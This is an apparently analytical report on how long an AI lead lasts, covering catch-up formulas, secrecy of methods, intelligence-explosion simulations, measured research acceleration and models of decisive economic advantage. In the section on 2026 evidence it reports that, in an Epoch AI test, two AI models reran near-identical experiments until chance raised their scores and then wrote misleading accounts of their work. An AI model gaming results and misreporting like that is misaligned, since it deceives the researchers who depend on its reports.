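In Gan's model, the follower's research follows a fixed path whatever the leader does. A real government might see a rival's pause as its best chance to get ahead and spend more, or it might decide there was less hurry. Gan lists investment that responds to a pause among the model's omissions, so we can't use the model to judge which reaction is more likely.

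### Using a pause to protect the lead

The leader can lengthen the catch-up time by cutting either of the follower's sources of progress. When the catch-up time is twice the lead, as in the example, the two are equally effective at first: a 10% cut in the follower's own research and a 10% cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months. Larger cuts in the full model give:

| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
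| None | 12.0 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Follower's own research cut by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

The first two changes roughly represent restrictions on chips, and the last represents better protection of methods. None of them adds more than three months, and Gan doesn't estimate their cost or feasibility.

The AI Futures Project thinks security could matter more than this. American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so if they race ahead, China may steal their most advanced models almost as soon as they finish them. A slower leader would have time to improve its security first, and might end up with a larger lead at the levels that matter most. Gan's equation doesn't include theft, which could close the whole gap in a day instead of by the 10% or so a month that diffusion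 does. If theft is likely, the twelve months are much too long for a leader with poor security, and it loses less by pausing early than the equation implies.

A pause may also leave the leader better off than when it stopped. The AI Futures Project expects that companies forbidden to train new models could still produce training data for later use, and that their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Gan's model keeps the leader at the same point on the scale during a pause, so it leaves out the jump a real leader could make on restarting. Any improvements the leader made during the pause would also give followers something new to copy, however.

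### A scale without a price

Gan's capability scale isn't tied to money, so a government can't use the model to work out how much more the follower would have to spend to catch up in nine months instead of twelve. The cost-based bound can be used to roughly convert waiting times into rates of cost decline. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and fivefold yearly growth, a six-month wait corresponds to costs falling 20-fold a year, and a twelve-month wait to costs falling only twofold. For the AI Futures Project to be right, a halt by the leader would have to remove most of the yearly fall in costs. That is a strong claim, since followers could still distill the leader's best existing model and use every method already published.

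The result also depends on the scale used to measure progress. At full speed, Gan's leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three months to cover the second. The follower's six-month lag at the start is a gap of only 0.06, while the leader covers about 0.7 in its last six months. If diffusion closed a fixed share of the gap on a scale that spread the 18 months evenly, it wouldn't do so on this one, and the catch-up time would change differently as the leader advanced. Nobody has shown on which scale, if any, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap.

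Past data could at least test Gan's general idea. If it is right, followers should have gained fastest when they were furthest behind, even after allowing for growth in their own compute. The lag of Chinese models has changed enough since 2023 to test this. If they progressed just as fast when they were close to the frontier, there would be little reason to expect a halted leader to stay ahead for longer than its original lead.

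## A leader that automates its own research

In Gan's model, the leader slows down or stops. Leading developers are now trying to speed up, by having their own AI models do more of the research behind the next ones. Faster research can lengthen a lead, but it also makes existing capabilities cheaper sooner, and a follower that can use the new methods gains as much from them as the leader does. The same speed-up can therefore halve a lead or double it, depending on who gets the methods.

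### One speed-up, three outcomes

If the decline rate is 3 and both developers' compute grows fourfold a year, each developer's effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, the lead can then last at most 11 months.

Suppose the leader's algorithms improve m times as fast, so that one year brings the progress that used to take m years. With m = 3, a year's research makes algorithms 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3) instead of 3 times. Compute still grows fourfold a year, so the leader's effective compute grows 108-fold (4 × 27).

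If followers get every new method at once, their effective compute grows just as fast, and the lead shrinks to

L = ln R / (m × ln r + ln g),

which is six months. The leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute, but the follower now needs only about half as long to make up a tenfold difference.

If the leader keeps its methods to itself, the follower carries on at the old pace. After t years, the gap has grown from ln R to ln R + (m − 1) × t × ln r, so the follower will reach the leader's newest level after a further

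L = (ln R + (m − 1) × t × ln r) / (ln r + ln g).

That is 22 months after one year of secret progress, and each further year adds almost 11 months.

The follower might also repeat the leader's path after a fixed delay. Suppose a developer's research speeds up once its own models are good enough to help, and the follower gets such a model 11 months after the leader. The follower's research then speeds up too, and it stays 11 months behind. But the leader now makes much more progress in 11 months, so the capability gap is wider.

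| After one year of faster research by the leader | Lead | Leader's effective compute as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Followers get every method at once | 6 months | 10 |
| The leader's methods stay secret | 22 months | 90 |
| The follower repeats the leader's path | 11 months | 77 |

The first two rows can be calculated more simply from the rise in the leader's overall pace, which is 1.9-fold on a logarithmic scale. Sharing the methods divides the old lead by 1.9, while keeping them secret adds 0.9 years to the lead every year. If the pace exactly doubled, sharing would halve any lead and secrecy would add a year to it annually, whatever the values of R, r and g.

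Outsiders would be slow to notice a secret speed-up, because the measured lag depends only on when the leader passed the follower's current level. In the example, the follower spends the first 11 months reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up, so the measured lag doesn't change. After a year the lag measures 11.5 months, but the follower is 22 months away from the leader's newest level. If methods are shared instead, the measured lag starts falling immediately and reaches six months within half a year.

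Most secrets eventually get out. If each method reaches the follower s years after the leader starts using it, the lead settles at

L = (ln R + s × m × ln r) / (m × ln r + ln g).

With a six-month delay, the lead is 14 months at the old pace of research and 10 months at m = 3. As m rises, the spending ratio matters less, and the lead approaches the six months that a secret lasts. A leader with very fast research would then gain more from a security team that kept its methods secret for an extra month than from a bigger budget.

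### Can the leader keep the gains?

Years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a soft takeoff, in which AI transforms the world gradually, could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. The faster technology advances, the shorter the lead a project needs, because a rival one year behind has much less advanced technology. He guessed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough.

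When he reviewed the argument later, he noticed that fast progress also shrinks a project's lead in time. He imagined a leading project that makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. This is like a car race in which a strong wind pushes both cars along. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the 20th century.

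The formulas support his claim. If the follower's algorithms improve 90% as fast as the leader's after the speed-up, then a year later the gap in effective compute has grown from tenfold to 14-fold, but the lead has fallen from 11 months to seven. The follower needs much less help than that to keep the lead from growing in the first year. If the leader's algorithms improve three times as fast as before and the follower's twice as fast, the lead after a year is still about 11 months.

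Whether the shorter lead is worse for the leader depends on what makes an advantage decisive. Kokotajlo's first version assumed that it was the lead in calendar time, and that the lead needed got shorter as progress sped up. In the review, he suspected that the gap in ideas would be a better measure. If he is right, shared progress doesn't change the leader's chances, because the leader still has ten times the effective compute. A follower that stays exactly 11 months behind would still be in growing danger.

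The economist Parker Whitfill doubts that a leader can keep the benefits of automated research at all. He was responding to the idea, which he attributes to Amodei and others, that self-improving AI could lock in America's lead over China. If OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps train GPT-7, which helps train GPT-8, a follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would take the lead after spending far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

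The follower would still have to pay for GPT-9's training run and for the chips to test GPT-8's ideas, so Whitfill's argument is strongest against a leader whose rivals have plenty of compute. A follower with a tenth of the chips could rent the same AI researcher but would run far fewer experiments with it, and so would get only part of the leader's speed-up.

The simplest reply to Whitfill is that OpenAI needn't release GPT-8. It could use its best model internally and sell a weaker general model, a very capable but narrow one, or things the AI has made. It could also limit how much outsiders can run the model, which would be enough to stop them from automating their own research with it if that takes a lot of inference. Or it could forbid customers to use the model to build competitors, though Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that this could work, legally or technically. Developers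 already make smaller trade-offs like these. For example, OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models, partly so that competitors can't train on it.

A leader that keeps its best model private loses revenue it could have spent on chips. If this cuts the growth of its compute from fourfold to threefold a year, its compute advantage falls from 10 times to 7.5 times over the year. But at m = 3, a year of secret algorithmic progress multiplies the gap by nine, so secrecy is easily worth the lost sales if the only goal is a longer lead. At m = 1.2, secret progress multiplies it by only 1.25, which doesn't make up for the slower compute growth, so the gap ends the year slightly smaller than it began.

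A private model can still be stolen, and the faster the leader moves, the more there is to steal. In the example, a thief who took the model after a year of secret progress could gain the equivalent of a 90-fold increase in effective compute overnight. AI may also make theft easier, if models help attackers more than defenders. The risk of theft is a reason to doubt the fixed-delay case's assumption that a lead would stay the same length in months throughout a period of rapid progress.

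Stealing one model, however, lets the follower match the leader only briefly. At a growth rate of 108-fold a year, the leader's effective compute more than triples in three months. To keep up, the follower would need to steal again or run the stolen model as a researcher on enough chips of its own. It would also have to learn the methods used to build the model, which the parameters alone don't reveal.

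### What a six-month lead could contain

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast automated research could become. A software intelligence explosion is rapid progress in which AI systems improve the algorithms and data behind their successors without needing more chips. Forethought's simulation begins when AI can do all of a developer's research, which it defines as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. The developer then has 900 times as much thinking but no extra compute.

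Three numbers drive the results:

| | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up: how much faster software improves than it did in 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Returns to research: how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limit: years of progress left, at the recent pace, before software can't get better | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers get in each other's way and their experiments still need chips. Surveys of AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 to 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median estimate to be cautious.

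The returns to research, written ρ here, determine what happens next. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/ρ − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p, with a median of 0.3, allows for the limited benefit of adding researchers in parallel. At ρ = 1.2, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At ρ = 0.6, each takes 15% longer. The simulation also lowers ρ after every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit and progress stops.

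Since nobody knows the right values, Forethought ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the ranges for each of many runs. The distance to the limit was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. For the other parameters, including p, every doubling was equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 came up as often as one between 16 and 32. The developer made at least three years of progress within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18%. In 41% of runs, it made three years of progress within four months.

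A year of progress here means the combined gain from chips and software in a recent year, which Forethought estimates at a tenfold increase in effective compute. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so software alone would need six years' worth of improvements at its recent pace to produce three years of overall progress.

A six-month lead contains whatever progress the leader made in the last six months:

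| Leader's pace | What six months contain, at the recent pace | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 6 months of progress | 3-fold |
| Three years in one | 18 months | 32-fold |
| Ten years in one | 5 years | 100,000-fold |

For comparison, Forethought notes that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and three more to get from there to OpenAI's o3. A follower six months behind is half of one of those steps behind in the second row, and nearly two steps behind in the third. Forethought also cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective compute might be worth a thousand times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A government that assumes a six-month lead means what it has meant so far could badly overestimate or underestimate its position.

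The percentages depend heavily on judgement. Forethought started its estimate of ρ from data on image recognition, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort. Forethought doubled this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it again, to about 4, to include improvements made after pre-training. It then cut the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger clusters on which to find easy gains, and to 1.2 because discoveries should get harder by 2030. Without the initial doubling, the final figure would be well below 1, and progress would slow down from the start.

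Forethought says it puts little faith in the specific numbers. It also warns that weaker AI systems may make the easiest discoveries before full automation arrives, leaving less progress for the explosion itself, although a version of the model with a gradual build-up gave similar results. The researchers Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would get past a single tenfold improvement in algorithms. Their main objection also matters for a leader's secrecy. If experiments on scarce chips are the real bottleneck, m will stay low and the leader will have less to hide.

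### When software stops improving

The simulation has only one developer, so we need the earlier formulas to see how the limit on software would affect a lead. Suppose algorithms can become at most 1,000 times as efficient as they are at the start. (This is lower than Forethought's range, but it keeps the example short.) At m = 3, a leader that keeps its methods secret reaches that limit in 2.1 years. By then the follower's algorithms are only ten times as efficient as at the start. The leader has 1,000 times the follower's effective compute, with a factor of 100 from algorithms and 10 from chips, and its lead is 33 months.

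After that, only the follower's algorithms improve, and the lead starts to shrink. If there is a limit, a secret head start is temporary, because the follower eventually finds the same methods or equally good ones. In Forethought's version, the leader slows down well before the limit, so the follower would start closing the gap earlier.

But the lead doesn't go back to 11 months. It settles at 20. Once both developers have reached the limit, the catch-up cost no longer falls through better methods, and the follower has to make up the tenfold difference by buying more compute:

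L = ln R / ln g.

So the limit removes the leader's advantage in methods and makes its advantage in chips last longer. That should help a country with more chips than its rivals and hurt a developer whose lead depends on better algorithms.

### How much faster is research in 2026?

The best public evidence on m comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though AI companies give it free use of their models.

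METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

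These figures describe overall progress, but the formulas use the speed-up in algorithms alone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithms must have sped up by more than overall progress did. With r = 3 and g = 4, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires m = 3, the value in the example. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) derives an algorithmic speed-up of 2.5 to 3 from a doubling of overall progress.

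| Overall speed-up | m | Lead if followers get the methods | Lead after a year of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 10 months | 12 months |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 1.9 | 3.0 | 6 months | 22 months |
| 2.9 | 5.3 | 4 months | 34 months |

All four rows start from the same 11-month lead. Secrecy makes some difference even at the lowest estimate, and at the highest it leaves the follower nearly three years behind instead of a few months.

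The second row is METR's estimate when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why it is lower: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If rivals have sped up 1.4-fold while Anthropic sped up 1.9-fold, an 11-month lead would have become 12 months after a year. Rivals may have sped up less, since the 1.4 figure includes Anthropic.

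METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. How long a lead lasts depends less on what causes the acceleration than on whether rivals can copy it. Rivals can copy a new training method, but not an AI researcher that only Anthropic can run, at least until they build one as good.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she puts the boost needed today at roughly tenfold, which she describes as every researcher living through ten days for each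 day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar boost of 12-fold.

She thinks the acceleration could compound, since better models would speed up research further, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case m wouldn't stay at 3, and a secret lead would grow by more each year than in the table. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a year of data is not much to extrapolate a compounding process from, and Forethought's adjustments show that the returns to research could easily be too low for progress to accelerate.

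Anthropic's own estimate was not far from METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended stock market filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

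Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Its safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. But The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Both may be true if AI has sped up some important steps without much effect on the whole, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and the company hasn't published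 a figure for m.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that shows how much of research AI still couldn't do alone. Epoch gave 3,000 chip-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique. It compared the results with a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The two models hadn't seen the paper about that method and couldn't use the internet. Adjusted for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older ideas. Fable 5's technique achieved nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores and wrote misleading accounts of what they had done, so people would have had to check everything.

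This doesn't contradict METR, because a model that can't carry out a project alone can still save a researcher most of the week. But Forethought's simulation starts from full automation, so its initial eightfold speed-up in software shouldn't be applied to the models that Epoch AI tested. Epoch AI's test covered only one task, and companies have better models internally.

In the same experiment, newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial copy, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up. If a published method is that hard to reproduce, a follower can't catch up quickly just by giving a leader's papers to an AI. The follower still needs people who can get methods to work, so some delay remains even when nothing is secret.

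### Are the faster developers pulling away?

If Anthropic alone had sped up and kept its methods secret, other large developers should be falling behind. They weren't in the autumn of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon, with a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index, was the closest a Gemini model had been to the frontier since February. It tied Claude Fable 5.1, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better. Google, which had reported no speed-up, had therefore gained ground on Anthropic, which had doubled its pace. According to Decrypt, Google credited the model's unusually good score to more compute and investment. In November, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which put Google further behind again, but found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within about a week of its release.

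Smaller followers' lags are harder to interpret. Suppose Chinese and open-weight developers were seven months behind, the average Epoch AI found for Chinese models, when Anthropic sped up in October 2025. A year later, with an overall speed-up of 1.9, the measured lag should be about four months if the methods spread at once and about nine if they stayed secret. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November is closer to four months. Lags measured earlier in the year are weak evidence either way. In June, eight months after the speed-up began, followers were still reaching levels from around the time it started, so a secret acceleration would have lengthened the measured lag by just two weeks.

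These comparisons also leave out the leaders' internal models, which matter most here. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear once the internal models are included, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Followers may be keeping up with the leaders' public models while falling behind their internal ones.

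Anthropic evidently thinks it has something to protect. It redacted METR's public report, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

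## The RAND model of when a lead stops closing

A leader that automates its research pulls further ahead as long as followers lack its methods. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks whether a lead in AI could also keep growing because the leader's whole economy does better. He compares two economies, which could be single countries or blocs of allies, in a future where AI can do any work people can.

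He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the economy's own feedback makes an early lead reinforce itself. The gaps in productivity and income widen, and the leader's constraints loosen while the follower's tighten. Without a large outside shock, the follower can't feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. The term covers only resources, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term, decisive strategic advantage, means enough power to dominate everyone else. A country could have the first without using it to get the second.

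### Gaps that feed each other

Sytsma tracks three gaps between leader and follower: technology quality (x), which is how productive each unit of human or AI labour is; deployment (z), which is how much AI the economy has put to work; and hardware (h), meaning chips, data centres and power. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Parity is therefore 0, a twofold lead is 0.7 and a hundredfold lead is 4.6. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

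dx/dt = λx × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λz × z

dh/dt = μ × y + λh × h,

where y is the gap in income. The λ terms describe what each gap does by itself. A negative λ means that it shrinks, because the follower copies, invests or adopts late what the leader adopted early. At λ = −0.14, a gap halves in five years. The other terms link the gaps. Running more AI produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology is worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer country can buy more hardware (μ).

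If the deployment gap grows larger than the hardware gap, the leader doesn't have enough chips to run all the AI it wants. The model then adds a term, −τ(z − h), that pulls the deployment gap back toward the hardware gap. It also replaces z with h in the first equation, since only AI that is running produces experience.

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is x + z. To model a slow response, Sytsma adds a fourth gap, for capital. In that case, if a combined technology and deployment gap of 1 suddenly opens, the income gap starts at 0.7 (a twofold difference) and rises towards 1 (2.7-fold), getting halfway there in about ten years. The model has four cases, because capital can respond quickly or slowly, with or without a hardware shortage.

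### The simplest case

With fast capital and plenty of hardware, only x and z matter. For a given technology gap, deployment settles where ρ × x balances its own decay, at z = ρx/(−λz). Putting this into the first equation shows that the technology gap shrinks only if

λx × λz > βρ,

with λx + λz below zero. The left side is the strength of diffusion and adjustment, and the right side is the strength of the feedback loop from technology to deployment and back. If the loop is stronger, any lead grows, however small it was at the start.

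Sytsma gives four illustrative sets of numbers. The last column follows from his equations.

| | λx | λz | β | ρ | λx × λz | βρ | Gap, if hardware is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.005 | halves every 3.9 years |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.08 | doubles every 5.2 years |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | doubles every year |
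| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | doubles every 4.9 years |

These gaps are logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio between the two economies. A twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

The "stable gap" is stable only because hardware is scarce. When hardware limits deployment and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps shrink if λx × (λh + μ) > βμ and λx + λh + μ < 0. Sytsma's stable-gap numbers barely meet both conditions, and the gap takes over 30 years to halve.

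The flywheel fails the first condition, so it diverges even when hardware is scarce. If the leader starts 28% ahead in everything, it reaches a hundredfold income advantage in about three years when hardware is plentiful and 13 years when it is scarce. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but the follower also becomes unable to afford it. Slow capital, by contrast, only delays the effect on incomes when hardware is plentiful and doesn't change the outcome.

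### Why an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary

Sytsma uses "intelligence explosion" for any positive λx, meaning that a technology lead increases its own growth. He assumes that λz is always negative, so a positive λx makes λx × λz negative, and the gap grows whatever β and ρ are. An intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient for a decisive advantage, but not necessary. In the flywheel, each gap would close on its own, and both grow only because each widens the other.

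In the other route without an explosion, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, and it takes a lot of spending. If the technology and hardware gaps would each halve in five years on their own, the moat holds at μ = 0.1 as long as β is above about 0.06. He matches μ = 0.003 to recent spending on cloud infrastructure, which is a few tenths of a percent of world output. At that level β would have to be above 6, and he never considers a value above 1.

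### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely.

| | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | research on how fast knowledge becomes obsolete; estimates of automated AI research |
| λz, deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | the spread of smartphones |
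| λh, hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | time to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | from recent spending to a wartime effort of 10% of output |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 | no precedent |

The leader also got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it made extra gains in all three areas. To measure extreme dominance, Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. A leader that started with the same income as the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to reach that ratio.

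| Head start | Capital | Gaps shrink | Gaps grow, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes the gaps larger but hardly changes how many runs converge, because the size of the lead doesn't appear in the stability condition. In the middle group, the leader is on average only 30% richer than the follower after 20 years, a milder outcome than "decisive" suggests.

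Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion, 80 came from the hardware moat and two came from the flywheel alone. Flywheel runs are rare partly because growing deployment soon runs into a hardware shortage, and the run then counts as a moat. Sytsma's online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took only three years.

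The 96% share for intelligence explosions reflects the range chosen for λx more than it reflects the world. If every value from −0.30 to 0.50 is equally likely, about 62% of runs have an explosion from the start, and all of these diverge. Of the remaining 1,500 or so runs, a little over half converge and about 5% reach a hundredfold gap. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, the figures for these remaining runs are more relevant than the totals in the table.

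### When the follower fights back

Sytsma then reran the hundredfold cases with the follower trying to hold the leader back once the income gap reached fivefold. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which weakens β, μ, λx and λh and increases the effect of hardware shortages. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, procurement rules and platform limits to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, which mainly weakens ρ. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

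| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Where strong denial fails to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by about 1.3 years in cases with an explosion and seven years in cases without one. If it starts while the gap is still small, it prevents a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the explosion cases, twice as many as if it starts when the gap is fivefold.

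Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. This fits the cases with an explosion better than the others. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well at any of the early starting points, and at a fivefold gap, moving from weak to strong denial triples the success rate. These results come from only about 80 runs.

The policies do poorly against an explosion partly because their assumed effects are small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5, so in most explosion runs it stays well above zero. A policy that stopped the leader's technology from improving itself would work, but Sytsma doesn't test one. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial, since it would need control over something the leader can't make or buy elsewhere. Today the leader, the United States, restricts chip sales to the follower,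 China.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so more AI always means proportionally more work done. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and concludes that a decisive advantage could still emerge, but he covers only elasticities of substitution above 1. Suppose AI already does nine times as much work as people. If the two are perfect substitutes, 10% more AI adds about 9% to total effective labour. If they are good but imperfect substitutes (an elasticity of 2), it adds 7.5%, which weakens the feedback a little. At an elasticity of 0.5, where people and AI need each other to get things done, his formula gives an increase of only 1%. That increase keeps shrinking as AI spreads, so the feedback would die out on its own.

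The assumption that the equations are linear matters more, because it means the feedback never weakens, however large the gap gets. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing forever. An intelligence explosion might also end, as it does in Forethought's simulation when software reaches its limit. Suppose λx is 0.5 for three years and −0.14 after that, with no other feedback. A twofold technology lead would grow to 22-fold in the first three years, then fall below fivefold within the next five years and return to about twofold within ten.

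The upper limit for λx also looks too high for large gaps. Sytsma starts from software efficiency that doubles every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms, and assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast. He counts half of software progress towards technology quality and assumes that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. That is the amount the gap grows in a year, but the equation multiplies it by the size of the gap, also in logarithms. The two agree only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. A gap growing by a steady 0.5 a year would take six years to go from fivefold to a hundredfold, but with λx at 0.5 it takes two. The times to extreme dominance are therefore probably too short.

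In the slow-capital case, both economies save the same fixed share of their income, and hardware spending follows income. A real government that saw itself falling behind could spend a larger share. If the leader's income were twice its own, it could match the leader's hardware budget by doubling its share. But if the leader's income were a hundred times larger, a leader spending 10% of it on hardware would be spending ten times everything the follower produces. This limit on what a follower can spend is a better argument for acting early than the simulations provide.

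The simulations also never start with the follower ahead in anything. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, found that the United States keeps a steady lead while AI assists workers. Once AI works independently, output depends more on the number and capability of AI agents, and China could narrow the gap or even take the lead. Sytsma himself points out that China is good at large-scale deployment and construction. If so, the same feedback could favour the country with the weaker models.

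Diffusion could also be stronger than Sytsma assumes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad. Their AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow everyone else only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they wouldn't become 100 times faster if the leader's progress did. In Sytsma's linear term, by contrast, diffusion removes a fixed share of the gap each year, so it transfers more knowledge as the gap grows.

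### What each outcome requires of catch-up costs

Treating technology quality as effective compute, though the two differ, gives a rough link to the basic bound. In that bound, if both sides share methods and their budgets grow at the same rate, the leader always has R times the follower's effective compute. This constant ratio is exactly the border between Sytsma's two outcomes.

The gap closes only if the follower improves faster than the leader. Halving a tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale means cutting it to 3.2-fold. To do that in five years, if the leader's methods improve threefold a year and both developers' compute grows fourfold a year, the compute the follower needs to reach a given capability has to fall about 3.8-fold a year.

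An intelligence explosion requires the leader's methods to improve faster than the catch-up cost falls, by a margin that increases with the gap. At λx = 0.1 and a tenfold gap, the catch-up cost would fall about 2.4-fold a year while the leader's methods improved threefold. The follower would wait longer for each new level, so the lead on any one capability would be finite, but no fixed number of months would limit the lead on all future capabilities.

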